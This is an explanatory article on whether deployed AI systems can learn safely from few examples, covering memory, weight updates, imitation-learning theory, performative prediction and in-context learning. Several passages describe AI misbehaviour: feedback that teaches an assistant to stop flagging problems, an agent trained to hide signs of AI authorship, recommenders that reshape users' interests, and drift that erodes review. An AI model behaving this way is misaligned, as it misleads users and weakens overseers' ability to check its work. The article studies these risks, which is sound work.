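# Learning in use: whether deployed AI systems can adapt safely from few examples and little supervision

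## How a deployed AI system learns, and from whom

Adaptation in use is any change in a released AI system's behaviour that results from what it encounters while people use it. An assistant adapts in use when it brings up a nut allergy its user mentioned last month. So does a coding model when its maker retrains it every few hours on programmers' reactions to its suggestions. These systems tend to learn each thing from very few examples, often one, and in most cases nobody checks what they learned. Theory, experiments and the record of live products can help show whether systems can learn this way and stay as safe as they were at release.

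A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text piece by piece. Its developer trains it by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer usually finishes training before testing and releasing the model, then leaves the weights unchanged until the next version. This helps with safety because customers use the same weights that passed the tests. If the model learns after release, it can come to differ from the one that was tested, which is why some object that pre-release tests lose their meaning.

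Few-shot learning means learning a task from a handful of examples instead of a large labelled dataset. LLMs made this possible without further training. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper on agents that learn over long stretches of work, dates this change to 2020, when researchers showed that a pretrained model could learn a wide range of tasks from demonstrations in its input while its weights stayed fixed. This is called in-context learning, and people use it when they paste two sample emails into a chatbot and ask for a third in the same style.

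### Where a lesson goes

A lesson has to be stored somewhere if it is to affect what the system does next. There are three places, or channels: the current conversation (context, *c*), text or tools saved outside the model (memory, *m*), and the weights themselves (*θ*). At step *t* the system draws an action *a*, which may be a sentence, a software command or the movement of a robot arm, from a policy π, a probability distribution over possible actions:

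aₜ ~ π( · | θₜ, mₜ, cₜ)

Feedback *f* may follow, and an update rule *U* then changes one or more of the channels:

(θₜ₊₁, mₜ₊₁, cₜ₊₁) = U(θₜ, mₜ, cₜ, aₜ, fₜ)

In a plain chatbot without memory, *U* only ever touches *c*, which grows with each message and starts empty in the next conversation.

Other papers classify these routes slightly differently. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) counts two, context and weights, because a saved note has no effect until software loads it into the context. That describes the mechanism correctly, but a note that is reloaded months later poses different problems from a remark that is soon lost. It is therefore useful to treat memory separately, as *Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) does by distinguishing fast-changing history, durable memory and the model's parameters. Memory in this sense covers more than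 notes. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) also places skills (reusable procedures) and protocols in the software that surrounds a model.

The channels have different drawbacks. Mirtaheri and colleagues explain that experience placed in the context needs no training and helps on the very next task, but it takes up limited space and adds computation every time the model reads it. Storing experience in the weights uses no context space, but updating them takes substantial resources, and an update that helps with one task can damage performance on another. Researchers documented this problem, now called catastrophic forgetting, in small neural networks as early as 1989. A model's safety training is stored in the same weights, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out, so updates can damage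 it too.

Mirtaheri and colleagues gave a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, streams of related tasks in four settings, such as fixing issues in one code repository or repairing queries to one database. They scored the agent on each of 109 tasks before it could learn from that task, so any gain had to come from earlier ones. Replaying records of past attempts in the context raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4%. Training an adapter (a small set of extra weights beside the unchanged model) on top of the best replay method raised it to 51.6%, so most of the improvement came from text in the context. However, agents with replayed experience frequently skipped inspecting the current task and verifying their answer, and the added weight training helped restore those habits. The study used automatic graders to measure task success and did not measure safety directly, but an agent that stops checking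 because it has seen something similar before is a familiar hazard.

### One correction in three places

Suppose a freelance designer asks an AI assistant to draft an invoice, and the draft gives a single total that includes sales tax. The designer replies, "Put the tax on its own line."

If the designer writes the sentence in the conversation, it becomes part of *c*. The next draft lists the tax separately, and later invoices in that conversation probably will too. When the designer opens a new conversation a week later, the invoice has the old layout again.

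If the correction is saved as a note, it goes into *m*, perhaps as "Prefers tax on a separate line." Next week a retrieval step copies that line into *c* before the model drafts anything. This adds two possible sources of error. The note omits the word "invoice", so the preference may be applied to a price quotation or an expenses table. The retrieval step may also load the note when it is irrelevant. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay based partly on its author's own use of such systems, describes Kimi K2.5 bringing up a saved note in unrelated conversations, while Claude ignored the same note. The essay reports a general impression that newer models handle this better.

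As a weight update, the exchange becomes a training example: the request *x* and the corrected invoice *y*. The developer takes a small step that makes *y* more probable,

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; x, y),  with L = −log π(y | θₜ, x),

where *η* sets the size of the step and the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss *L* rises fastest. The step can move a great many weights at once, and those weights also write code, answer medical questions and decline dangerous requests. If all customers share *θ*, one designer's taste has nudged everybody's invoices. A separate adapter for each customer would contain the effect, at the price of storing and testing one adapter per customer.

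| | Remark in the conversation | Saved note | Weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | Until the conversation ends or runs out of room | Until someone edits or deletes it | Until later training overwrites it |
| Whom it reaches | This user | This user, or everyone who shares the file | Everyone on the same weights; one user with a personal adapter |
| Can a person read it? | Yes | Usually, if it is text and the product displays it | No; only its effects show |
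| Can someone undo it? | Yes, with a new conversation | Yes, by deleting every copy | Only by restoring an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), which discards every lesson since, or by removing the whole adapter |

Memory stored as text is harder to inspect and delete in a real product than the middle column suggests. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT made from it. A user who wants a fact gone has to remove the saved memory, the original chat, and any file or connected app that also contains it, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Choosing "Don't mention this again" leaves the source in place. Although text is readable in principle, the user sees only a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, which may not include every detail the system can draw on.

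### What the main products do

As of December 2026, the big consumer assistants learn about individual users mainly through memory. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory has developed. The first version, released in April 2024, saved notes during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads many conversations and writes memories without being asked. The 2026 version bases the whole memory system on that process and revises memories as time passes, so that "going to Singapore in July" later becomes a past trip. These changes moved the decision about what to keep from the user to the model.

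OpenAI's newer product, a personal agent called a dot, continues working between conversations. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, it starts with context from ChatGPT memory and "learns how you like to work" as the user reviews its work and gives feedback. Anthropic's Claude has a memory that it uses as context for later prompts. *How to edit Claude's memory* (Bonifacic, 2026) explains that users can edit or delete items and decide whether the memory may include sensitive topics. Google's Gemini also keeps details from chats, and *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) describes a recent summary page that shows them in one window.

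Coding agents follow the same pattern with files. Qiu notes that a project file such as CLAUDE.md carries a team's conventions from one session to the next while *θ* stays fixed. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that agents that run continuously generally adapt this way, mostly through stored and retrieved material, with little use of training steps.

Weights do change in response to users, but usually slowly. OpenAI may use personal accounts' chats and remembered information to improve its models when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on; by default, it does not train on content from business, enterprise, education or healthcare workspaces. The blog post *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues that adding user records to the training data for each new release should not count as continual learning. This distinction is useful for safety because a new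 release can be tested again before anyone uses it. The designer who corrected an invoice today doesn't benefit from that correction until the new release. However, Cursor, which makes a code editor, has updated its Composer model from live use as often as every five hours.

### Teachers and their signals

What a system can learn from an interaction depends on the kind of feedback it gets. An evaluative signal, such as a thumbs-up, a failed test, or a user asking the same thing again, indicates how good an action was. A directive signal shows what the system should have done instead, which is much more informative. If an invoice has six plausible layouts, a thumbs-down on one leaves five, and the layout may not have been the problem at all. The instruction "Put the tax on its own line" identifies both the problem and the fix.

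The richest directive signal comes from a demonstrator, who performs the whole task, as when the designer uploads a finished invoice or a worker guides a robot's arm through a movement. Demonstrations take effort, so they are rare. A user who corrects the system does less work and steps in only where something looks wrong, so the system learns nothing from errors nobody notices. A user who rates the output gives only a verdict, sometimes without intending to. Programmers who accept or reject a suggested change are rating it, and Qiu treats those decisions as rarer but better evidence than the automatic tests that coding agents run all day.

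Agents can learn from verdicts on outcomes and from corrections after the fact without any change to their weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave agents with fixed weights both kinds of signal and an external memory. An agent built on the model Mistral Large succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a version that looked things up in an unchanging document store, and the method solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks.

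Where people are too slow or expensive, developers use an AI judge, a model that scores or corrects another model's output. A judge can give either kind of signal in any quantity, but its systematic errors are repeated just as often. The model can also teach itself, either by writing its own notes, as in dreaming, or by training on its own better-informed answers. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested the second method, called self-distillation, with mixed results. In self-distillation, one copy of the model sees a successful attempt at the task, or the feedback on a failed one, and the ordinary copy is trained to produce answers closer to what the informed copy would have written.

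The other training method learns only from whether each attempt succeeds, which gives it little information. The agent makes 16 attempts at a task, and the method credits each attempt with its reward minus the group's average. If four attempts succeed with a reward of 1 and twelve fail with 0, the average is 0.25, so each success is credited with +0.75 and each failure with −0.25. If all 16 fail, every attempt is credited with 0 and the group provides no signal for updating the weights, so even a single correction would have taught the agent more.

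### Why nobody can check it all

ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. If a hundred million of them each produced one lesson a day, and a reviewer needed ten seconds per lesson, the review would take about 35,000 people working eight hours a day. The reviewers would be reading private conversations, and they often would not know the right answer. For example, only the designer of an invoice knows how they want it to look. In programming, automatic tests can do some of this checking. Qiu lists creative work, mental-health support and negotiation among the uses that lack an easy automatic check.

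Reviewers can also approve a lesson without having checked its consequences. If any subset of thirty individually harmless notes can enter the context together, there are about a billion possible combinations, even before counting what the user types. People supervising open-ended use can therefore only ever check a sample, and three different things can go wrong in the unchecked part.

A deployed assistant can drift, moving gradually away from the behaviour that its developer tested. For example, a designer might tell an assistant to be brief, then to stop asking for confirmation of totals, and then to send routine invoices directly. Each request is reasonable, but the assistant ends up sending bills that no one has read. Qiu warns that repeated changes to saved state can shift what a system refuses and how far it defers to its user, even when the weights *θ* stay fixed. A saved instruction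 can also become outdated as circumstances change. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling a research tool to fetch only peer-reviewed work. Much of the useful writing in the field then moved to preprints, and for months the old rule hid it without an error message.

How far drift can go depends on whether updates are bounded. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls updates unbounded when an agent can move arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that went through extensive tests before release. A bounded system satisfies, at every step *t*,

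D(πₜ, π₀) ≤ ε

where π₀ is the behaviour of the whole system at release and *D* is the largest difference, over all inputs, in the probability that the two policies give to any set of actions. *D* runs from 0 to 1, and ε has to be well below 1 for the bound to mean much. Limiting the size of each update is not enough, because a thousand steps of 0.001 can add up to the maximum. Limiting the length of the memory file is not enough either; "never ask for confirmation" is four words long. The essay treats boundedness as a matter of degree, and considers the risks of learning in use much more severe when updates are both unbounded and impossible to read.

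Unanticipated generalisation can happen in a single step, because one example is compatible with many rules and the system has to pick one. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a reporter who once asked ChatGPT for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, after which the chatbot remembered that the reporter did not care for lentils. The reason for the request could just as well have been an upset stomach or an overstocked cupboard. A mistaken note like this is visible and easy to delete, but when a system makes the same sort of guess in its weights, the developer finds out which rule it adopted by testing it on inputs that nobody had thought to connect with the example.

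The last worry is that feedback may reward the wrong thing, even if the system learns from it perfectly. If the designer gives a thumbs-up to invoices that look clean and a thumbs-down to those that arrive with a query about a missing tax number, the assistant will learn to stop raising queries. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this with people paid by the billable hour, who can become less honest about their time. It also cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI authorship. More examples would help a system that had guessed the wrong rule about lentils, but here they would only reinforce the assistant's habit of not mentioning the missing tax number.

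## What theory can guarantee when supervision is scarce

Proofs are attractive when people can't check most of what a system learns, because they cover cases that no reviewer has seen. But each proof depends on assumptions about the teacher, the learner and the world, and is of little use for a product that doesn't meet them. The oldest of these results are about learning from demonstrations.

### Why copying a good teacher can fail

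In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a system trains on records of a teacher's actions and learns to predict what the teacher would do in each situation. The records cover only situations the teacher encountered. A good driver rarely drifts onto the verge, for example, so the records contain almost no examples of how to get back from it. If a small error takes the learner there, it has few examples to follow, if any, and is more likely to make a second error.

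Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner picks the wrong action with probability *e* in the situations the teacher encounters. If *J* is the expected total cost, then

J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + T²e

The square appears because the learner has *T* chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to *T* steps. With *T* = 100 and *e* = 0.01, the bound allows up to 100 extra failed steps, so it doesn't rule out failure on every step. A learner that never recovers from its first mistake would do somewhat better. It has gone wrong by step *t* with probability 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and adding these probabilities over 100 steps gives about 37 failed steps on average. So a system that scores 99% on the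 teacher's situations could still fail on more than a third of the steps.

The remedy in the same paper is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first copies the teacher, then performs the task itself while the teacher records the right action for each situation the learner reaches. It trains on the old and new records together, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

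J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + uTe + a constant

Here *e* is the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and *u* measures how hard mistakes are to recover from. Specifically, *u* is the largest extra cost that one wrong action by the learner can cause if the teacher then does the rest of the task, compared with the teacher acting throughout. If the teacher can correct the mistake at once, *u* is 1, and the extra cost in the example is 1 plus the constant. If recovery takes five costly steps, the extra cost is 5 plus the constant. If one wrong action can ruin the whole task, *u* can be as high as 100, and the advantage over plain copying disappears.

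Ross and colleagues tested both methods on a racing game with a floating track. The learner trained only on a human's laps did not improve with more laps, because they were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of training, with roughly 1,000 labelled images per round, DAgger produced a driver that never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the learner that only copied the expert often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never demonstrated how to get free.

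More recent theory has made copying look better for text and worse for robots. The *T*² bound relates cost to error rate, but it does not settle how many demonstrations a learner needs. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies learners that use one set of weights for every step and minimise the logarithmic loss, −log π, the usual loss for language models. If the teacher always acts the same way in the same situation, the extra cost is at most of order *T* log|Π| / *n*, where *n* is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. This bound grows only linearly with *T*, even though the teacher never sees the learner act. The proof assumes that the teacher's policy is one of those the learner can choose from. Foster and colleagues still expect interactive teaching to help in practice, for reasons that the standard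 assumptions are too coarse to capture.

Robots choose forces and angles from continuous ranges instead of words from a fixed list. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a smooth, deterministic copy of a smooth, deterministic teacher can make errors that grow exponentially with *T*, even in stable systems, where disturbances die out by themselves. In the proof, two different physical systems fit the demonstrations, and whatever the learner does to imitate the teacher will destabilise one of them. More varied demonstrations help, as do policies that commit to several actions at a time. If the system is unstable, no method that only watches the teacher can avoid the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) responds to this result by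 studying changes in how robots execute actions and how people collect demonstrations.

DAgger has also been used to train language-model agents. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) trained two small coding models with a larger model as the teacher. Either the student or the teacher acted at each turn, with the teacher acting less often as training went on, and the teacher supplied the right action for every turn. On a test of real software issues, the smaller student solved 27.3% after DAgger and 22.9% after plain imitation, and the larger one solved 29.8% and 23.4%. The paper also measured how far the smaller student's choices diverged from the teacher's in situations the student had reached itself. With plain imitation, this divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10.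 This fits the theory well, but DAgger makes supervision more useful without reducing how much of it the learner needs. The teacher here labelled every turn, and the training took place before release.

### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

DAgger also lets the learner make the mistakes that the teacher will correct. This is harmless in the racing game because the kart returns to the centre of the track after every fall, but an agent can make mistakes that cannot be undone, such as emailing a client's tax records to a stranger.

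Most learning theory ignores this difference. It measures regret, the gap between the learner's results and those of a reference policy, and counts a learner as successful if the average regret per step falls towards zero. A learner can meet that standard while making a thousand errors in a million steps. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use a problem they call "Heaven or Hell" to illustrate why trial and error fails when errors are permanent. An agent faces two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It can only find out which is which by trying one, and it cannot undo that choice. The agent therefore needs outside information, such as advice from a mentor (a person or system it can ask for the right action).

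*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) formalizes the problem of avoiding irreparable harm with help from a mentor. At each step the agent sees an input *x* and either acts or asks the mentor, who demonstrates the right action. Let μₜ be the probability that step *t* passes without irreparable harm, given that none has happened yet. The agent's chance of getting through all *T* steps is the product μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T, and its regret is the mentor's chance minus its own. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Total regret therefore has to approach zero as *T* grows, which is much harder than reducing the average regret per step. The agent never observes μₜ, since there is no record of how likely a real accident was. The share of steps on which it asks for help should also fall towards zero.

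If the right actions can follow any pattern, no agent that asks for help at a vanishing rate can be guaranteed safe. Every such agent has a worst case in which its regret approaches 1, which means almost certain catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections and makes the right action in each one independent of the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It must guess in at least 9,000 sections and will be wrong in about half of them. If the risk changes as quickly with the input as the proof allows, a wrong guess adds an average risk of only 0.000025, but over a million steps the chance of survival drops to about 1 in 77,000. Real tasks may be easier than this worst case, but the example shows that asking occasionally does not make an agent safe unless it can also learn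 something about other cases from each answer.

Two further conditions make success possible. The first, local generalisation, requires that similar cases have similar right answers. If π is the mentor's policy and *x′* an earlier case, then

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

The first condition is that when the agent reuses the mentor's answer from *x′* in a new case *x*, safety changes by at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two cases. The second condition is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set of candidates that is simple enough to learn from examples. The standard measures of this simplicity are the VC and Littlestone dimensions, which describe how many different patterns of answers the set can produce. If only the VC dimension is finite, the proof also requires that the inputs are not too concentrated on a few troublesome cases.

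The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It normally follows a policy chosen according to these weights, but occasionally asks the mentor at random to keep the weights accurate. Before acting, it finds the nearest earlier case in which the mentor took the action it proposes. If that case is too far from the current one, it asks the mentor. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the distance check limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

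The 2025 paper extends this to agents whose actions determine what they encounter next, and that must also do the job well. It defines regret by starting the mentor and the agent in the same place and comparing the total reward each earns along its own path. Some earlier definitions measured an agent's performance only in the situations it had reached, so an agent in Hell could count as successful because no action there was better than any other. Plaut and colleagues proved that the new regret is at most *T* + 1 times the regret for avoiding catastrophe. If the regret for avoiding catastrophe shrinks towards zero, so does the average loss of reward per step.

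The guarantee is expensive, however. If it takes *n* numbers to describe a case, the number of questions grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Leaving out constants and logarithms, which can make the true figures much larger, this gives:

| Numbers needed to describe a case (*n*) | Questions in a million steps | Steps before the agent asks only 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 (3%) | 10⁸ |
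| 10 | 534,000 (53%) | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 934,000 (93%) | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

In the first row, the agent makes about 32 mistakes in the million steps, each of which adds at most about 0.001 × *L* to the risk of catastrophe. Language models usually describe a piece of text with thousands of numbers, so in practice this kind of agent would never stop asking questions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds barely improve on constant supervision when *n* is large and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent a set of examples at the start so that it doesn't have to ask about every kind of case. Today's models do start with such examples, but the theorem does not yet cover that situation.

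### Would the conditions hold in a real product?

The mentor must always answer before the agent acts and must follow a fixed policy. This is plausible for a surgeon overseeing a surgical robot or a safety driver in an autonomous car, and some robots already ask people for help. It is much less plausible for a personal agent that works while its user sleeps. Even in the table's case with the fewest questions, a person who needed ten seconds per answer would spend 88 hours answering. People also change their minds, and an agent that treats every old answer as permanent would keep applying outdated rules, like the research tool that kept hiding preprints.

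The guarantee is also limited by the mentor's competence, because it ensures only that the agent does nearly as well as the mentor. A designer can show an assistant how an invoice should look but may be wrong about the tax rate, and the agent could then make the same mistake. An AI judge could answer at any hour, but the agent would inherit its systematic errors. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

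Whether similar cases have similar right answers depends on how one measures similarity. The 2025 paper gives the example of two spots on X-rays, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a better description of the cases would place the two spots far apart. The same applies to language, where "delete the test database" and "delete the live database" differ by one word but should count as far apart. The agent therefore has to compute distances that reflect such differences. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which they call a major open problem. When a real detector misses an unfamiliar case, the agent acts without asking, and the theorem no longer limits how dangerous its action can be. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, but an assistant may not know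 that a client has closed the bank account on file.

The known set of policies is perhaps the hardest condition to meet, because nobody can list all the ways a user might want an assistant to behave. A small set probably leaves out the user's actual policy. If even the best policy in the set disagrees with the mentor in 1% of cases, mistakes continue at about that rate and the total risk no longer shrinks. A set large enough to include everything is harder to learn, and the bound on risk grows in proportion to the set's dimension. Foster and colleagues' result on copying has the same weakness.

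The design is the main thing that carries over to real products: an agent acts alone in familiar cases and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. The numerical guarantee does not carry over.

### When a model changes the data it learns from

So far the mentor's answers have not depended on what the agent did before. Users, however, react to the system, which then learns from their reactions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

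Let *P*(θ) be the distribution of data that appears once a model with weights θ is in use. Retraining chooses the next weights to minimise the average loss ℓ on those data:

θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from P(θₜ)

A model is stable if retraining returns the same weights. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single stable model under conditions on three quantities:

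- Sensitivity *s*: if the weights move by a distance *d*, the data move by at most *sd*.
- Smoothness *β*: if the weights or a data point move by *d*, the gradient of the loss changes by at most *βd*.
- Strong convexity *γ*: the loss curves upwards everywhere, so that at a distance *d* from its minimum the gradient is at least *γd*.

The argument compares two models, θ and θ′, and their retrained successors, G(θ) and G(θ′). On the data from θ′, the gradient at G(θ′) is zero, because that is the minimum. Switching to the data from θ moves the data by at most *s*‖θ − θ′‖, so the gradient at G(θ′) becomes at most *βs*‖θ − θ′‖. By strong convexity, that same gradient is at least *γ*‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖. Combining the two gives

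‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (sβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖

If *sβ/γ* is below 1, every round of retraining brings the two models closer together. When θ′ is the stable model, the weights therefore approach it geometrically.

Suppose a developer sets the length θ of an assistant's replies to match what users prefer, but users adapt to the replies they receive and come to prefer z = 10 + *s*θ lines. With the loss (z − θ)²/2, both *β* and *γ* are 1, so whether retraining settles depends only on *s*. If *s* = 0.5 and replies start at 10 lines, successive rounds of retraining give 15, 17.5 and 18.75 lines, approaching 20. If *s* = 1.2, they give 22, 36.4 and 53.7 lines, and the length keeps growing without limit.

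Perdomo and colleagues showed that all three conditions matter by constructing examples in which retraining fails to settle when any one of them is missing. In one example, the model jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however small the sensitivity is. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, still gives no convergence guarantee for ordinary retraining without these conditions. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) extends the guarantee somewhat. It measures changes in predictions instead of weights, and shows that retraining on data from the last two rounds multiplies the corresponding contraction factor by about 0.87. The new proof therefore covers some feedback loops that were slightly too strong for the old one.

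A language model does not meet the original conditions, because its loss is not strongly convex in its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the problem so that the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its weights. This suits users better, since they react to what a model does, not to its weights. But a developer would still have to know how strongly users react, and the theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, even though an assistant's users bring habits from earlier versions and competing products. When each round has only a finite sample, the original theorem requires *sβ/γ* to be below one half, and the sample size it needs grows exponentially with the number of features in the data, so this guarantee is weakest when a system learns from a few examples.

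### A stable model can still be a bad one

In the example above, replies settled at 20 lines, twice the length users would have preferred without the assistant's influence. The developer would measure zero error and see no problem, because the replies exactly match what users now prefer.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable model lies within a certain distance of the best one, but that distance grows with the sensitivity. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that when *sβ/γ* is between one half and 1, retraining may converge to the model with the highest loss. For example, suppose the loss is θ²/2 − zθ and the data respond to the model as z = 0.75θ. Each retraining step picks the best θ for the latest data, so starting from θ = 1 it gives 0.75, then 0.56, and approaches 0. The loss that the model actually incurs, once the data respond, is −0.25θ², which rises from −0.25 to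 −0.14 to −0.08 and toward its maximum of 0.

Minimising a model's loss after people have reacted to it can favour a model that makes people more predictable over one that forecasts more accurately. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which a model forecasts a biased coin and the forecast shifts the bias. With a moderate influence (both of the example's parameters set to 0.2), the stable model forecasts heads with a probability of 75% in one of the two possible cases, and heads comes up 75% of the time. Its average squared error is 0.1875. The model with the lowest loss forecasts 83% in that case, although heads comes up only 77% of the time. Its probabilities are less accurate, but its error is lower, at 0.1833, because its forecasts make the result more predictable.

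A news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by understanding its readers better, but also by changing their interests or driving away those who are hard to predict. The incentive to change the readership can exist without affecting a learner that considers only immediate results. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied which learning methods respond to this incentive, and whether changing the training method could make such a learner start doing so.

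One test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more at the current step but loses a full point at the next. The researchers trained learners to maximise only the immediate reward, so the intended behaviour was to defect, and simple learners did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. Although the reward was unchanged, large populations now often learned to cooperate, because learners that had cooperated earlier scored higher when the weakest were replaced. Even without this selection, a common method called Q-learning kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

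In a simulated news service, the same kind of selection made recommendations more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The mix of readers typically narrowed to a single type within a few hundred steps. Because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations influence readers, it doesn't measure how easily real people change. It does show that the choice of training method can increase the change. A company that trains several versions of an assistant on single replies, then keeps the version with the best monthly retention, selects in a similar way. Later experiments have looked for manipulation in language models trained on simulated users.

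Krueger and colleagues also tried a countermeasure, context swapping, which rotates learners among separate copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier influence. In the simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour, cooperation, to nearly the level of the ordinary learners, although it still reached 20% when populations were small and selection was frequent. Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation, so a developer cannot assume that moving versions between groups of users would remove the incentive to change those users.

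## Experiments on learning within a single conversation

Few products meet the conditions of these theorems, so evidence about real models has to come from experiments. The simplest experiments take place within a single conversation, where only the context *c* changes. A researcher asks the same model the same question with and without some earlier text, repeats this often enough to average out chance, and compares the answers. The weights are identical in both cases, so any remaining difference comes from the context. But a company can replace the model behind a product name between two runs, so Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, kept the date and raw output of every run.

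### How a model learns from its context

Brown and colleagues demonstrated in-context learning in a 2020 paper, which *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats as the most prominent work on the subject. Researchers have since proposed several explanations of how this learning works, which are partly compatible because they describe the process at different levels.

The most mechanical account concerns attention heads, which let a model use earlier text while it processes the current word. One kind, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and makes whatever followed it more likely to come next. If a contract mentions "Halvorsen Ceramics" once, the model will probably predict "Ceramics" after the next "Halvorsen", even if the firm never appeared in its training data. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction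 Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied how these heads form in a small model and found that the training time needed grows with the square of the context length.

Copying can't be the whole explanation, because the context often doesn't contain the answer to a new question. Other heads seem to carry a compact representation of the task, such as "translate into French", called a function vector. According to *When Context Sticks* (2026), Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in several language models and found that few-shot learning in the larger models depends mainly on function-vector heads. Induction heads may be precursors to these heads that appear earlier in training.

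Another account treats the examples as evidence about which task, or which character, the user has in mind. Let *h* be a hypothesis such as "these answers come from a narcissist" and *h′* its negation. Bayes' rule then gives

log [P(h | c) / P(h′ | c)] = log [P(h) / P(h′)] + log [P(c | h) / P(c | h′)]

The first term on the right is the model's starting inclination, and the second is the evidence in the context. Suppose the odds of *h* start at 1 to 1,000 and each example triples them. The probability of *h* is still under 3% after three examples, but it is 42% after six and 95% after nine. The behaviour would seem to change suddenly, even though each example has the same effect on the odds.

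Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, looked for this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They showed it up to 128 questions with answers typical of a particular persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. As the number of examples grew, the model's own answers changed slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. A version of the formula that gives later examples less weight predicted the model's answers in settings not used to fit it, with an average correlation of 0.98. This is strong evidence about behaviour on yes-or-no questions, but a good fit doesn't prove that the model computes these odds internally.

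The remaining account compares in-context learning to training. Suppose the task is to predict a number *y* from a number *x* with the rule y = wx, starting from w = 0. One step of gradient descent on half the sum of squared errors, with step size *η*, gives w = η Σ xᵢyᵢ. The prediction for a new *x* is then

ŷ = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢx)

This is a sum of the earlier answers, each weighted by how its question relates to the new one. Attention layers compute sums of this kind. With the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and a step size of 0.2, the prediction for 3 is 6. The number *w* exists only during the calculation, and no stored weight changes.

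*When Context Sticks* describes a proof that a single attention layer can carry out such a step, and later work that covers several steps and a broader class of problems. Some researchers argue that GPT-style models do something similar. But proving that an attention layer can do this doesn't show what a model trained on ordinary text has learned to do.

The evidence account has the most practical consequence for safety. If a model's behaviour can switch between the third example and the ninth, a developer who tests it with three examples learns little about what it will do with nine.

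### Bad examples that affect unrelated answers

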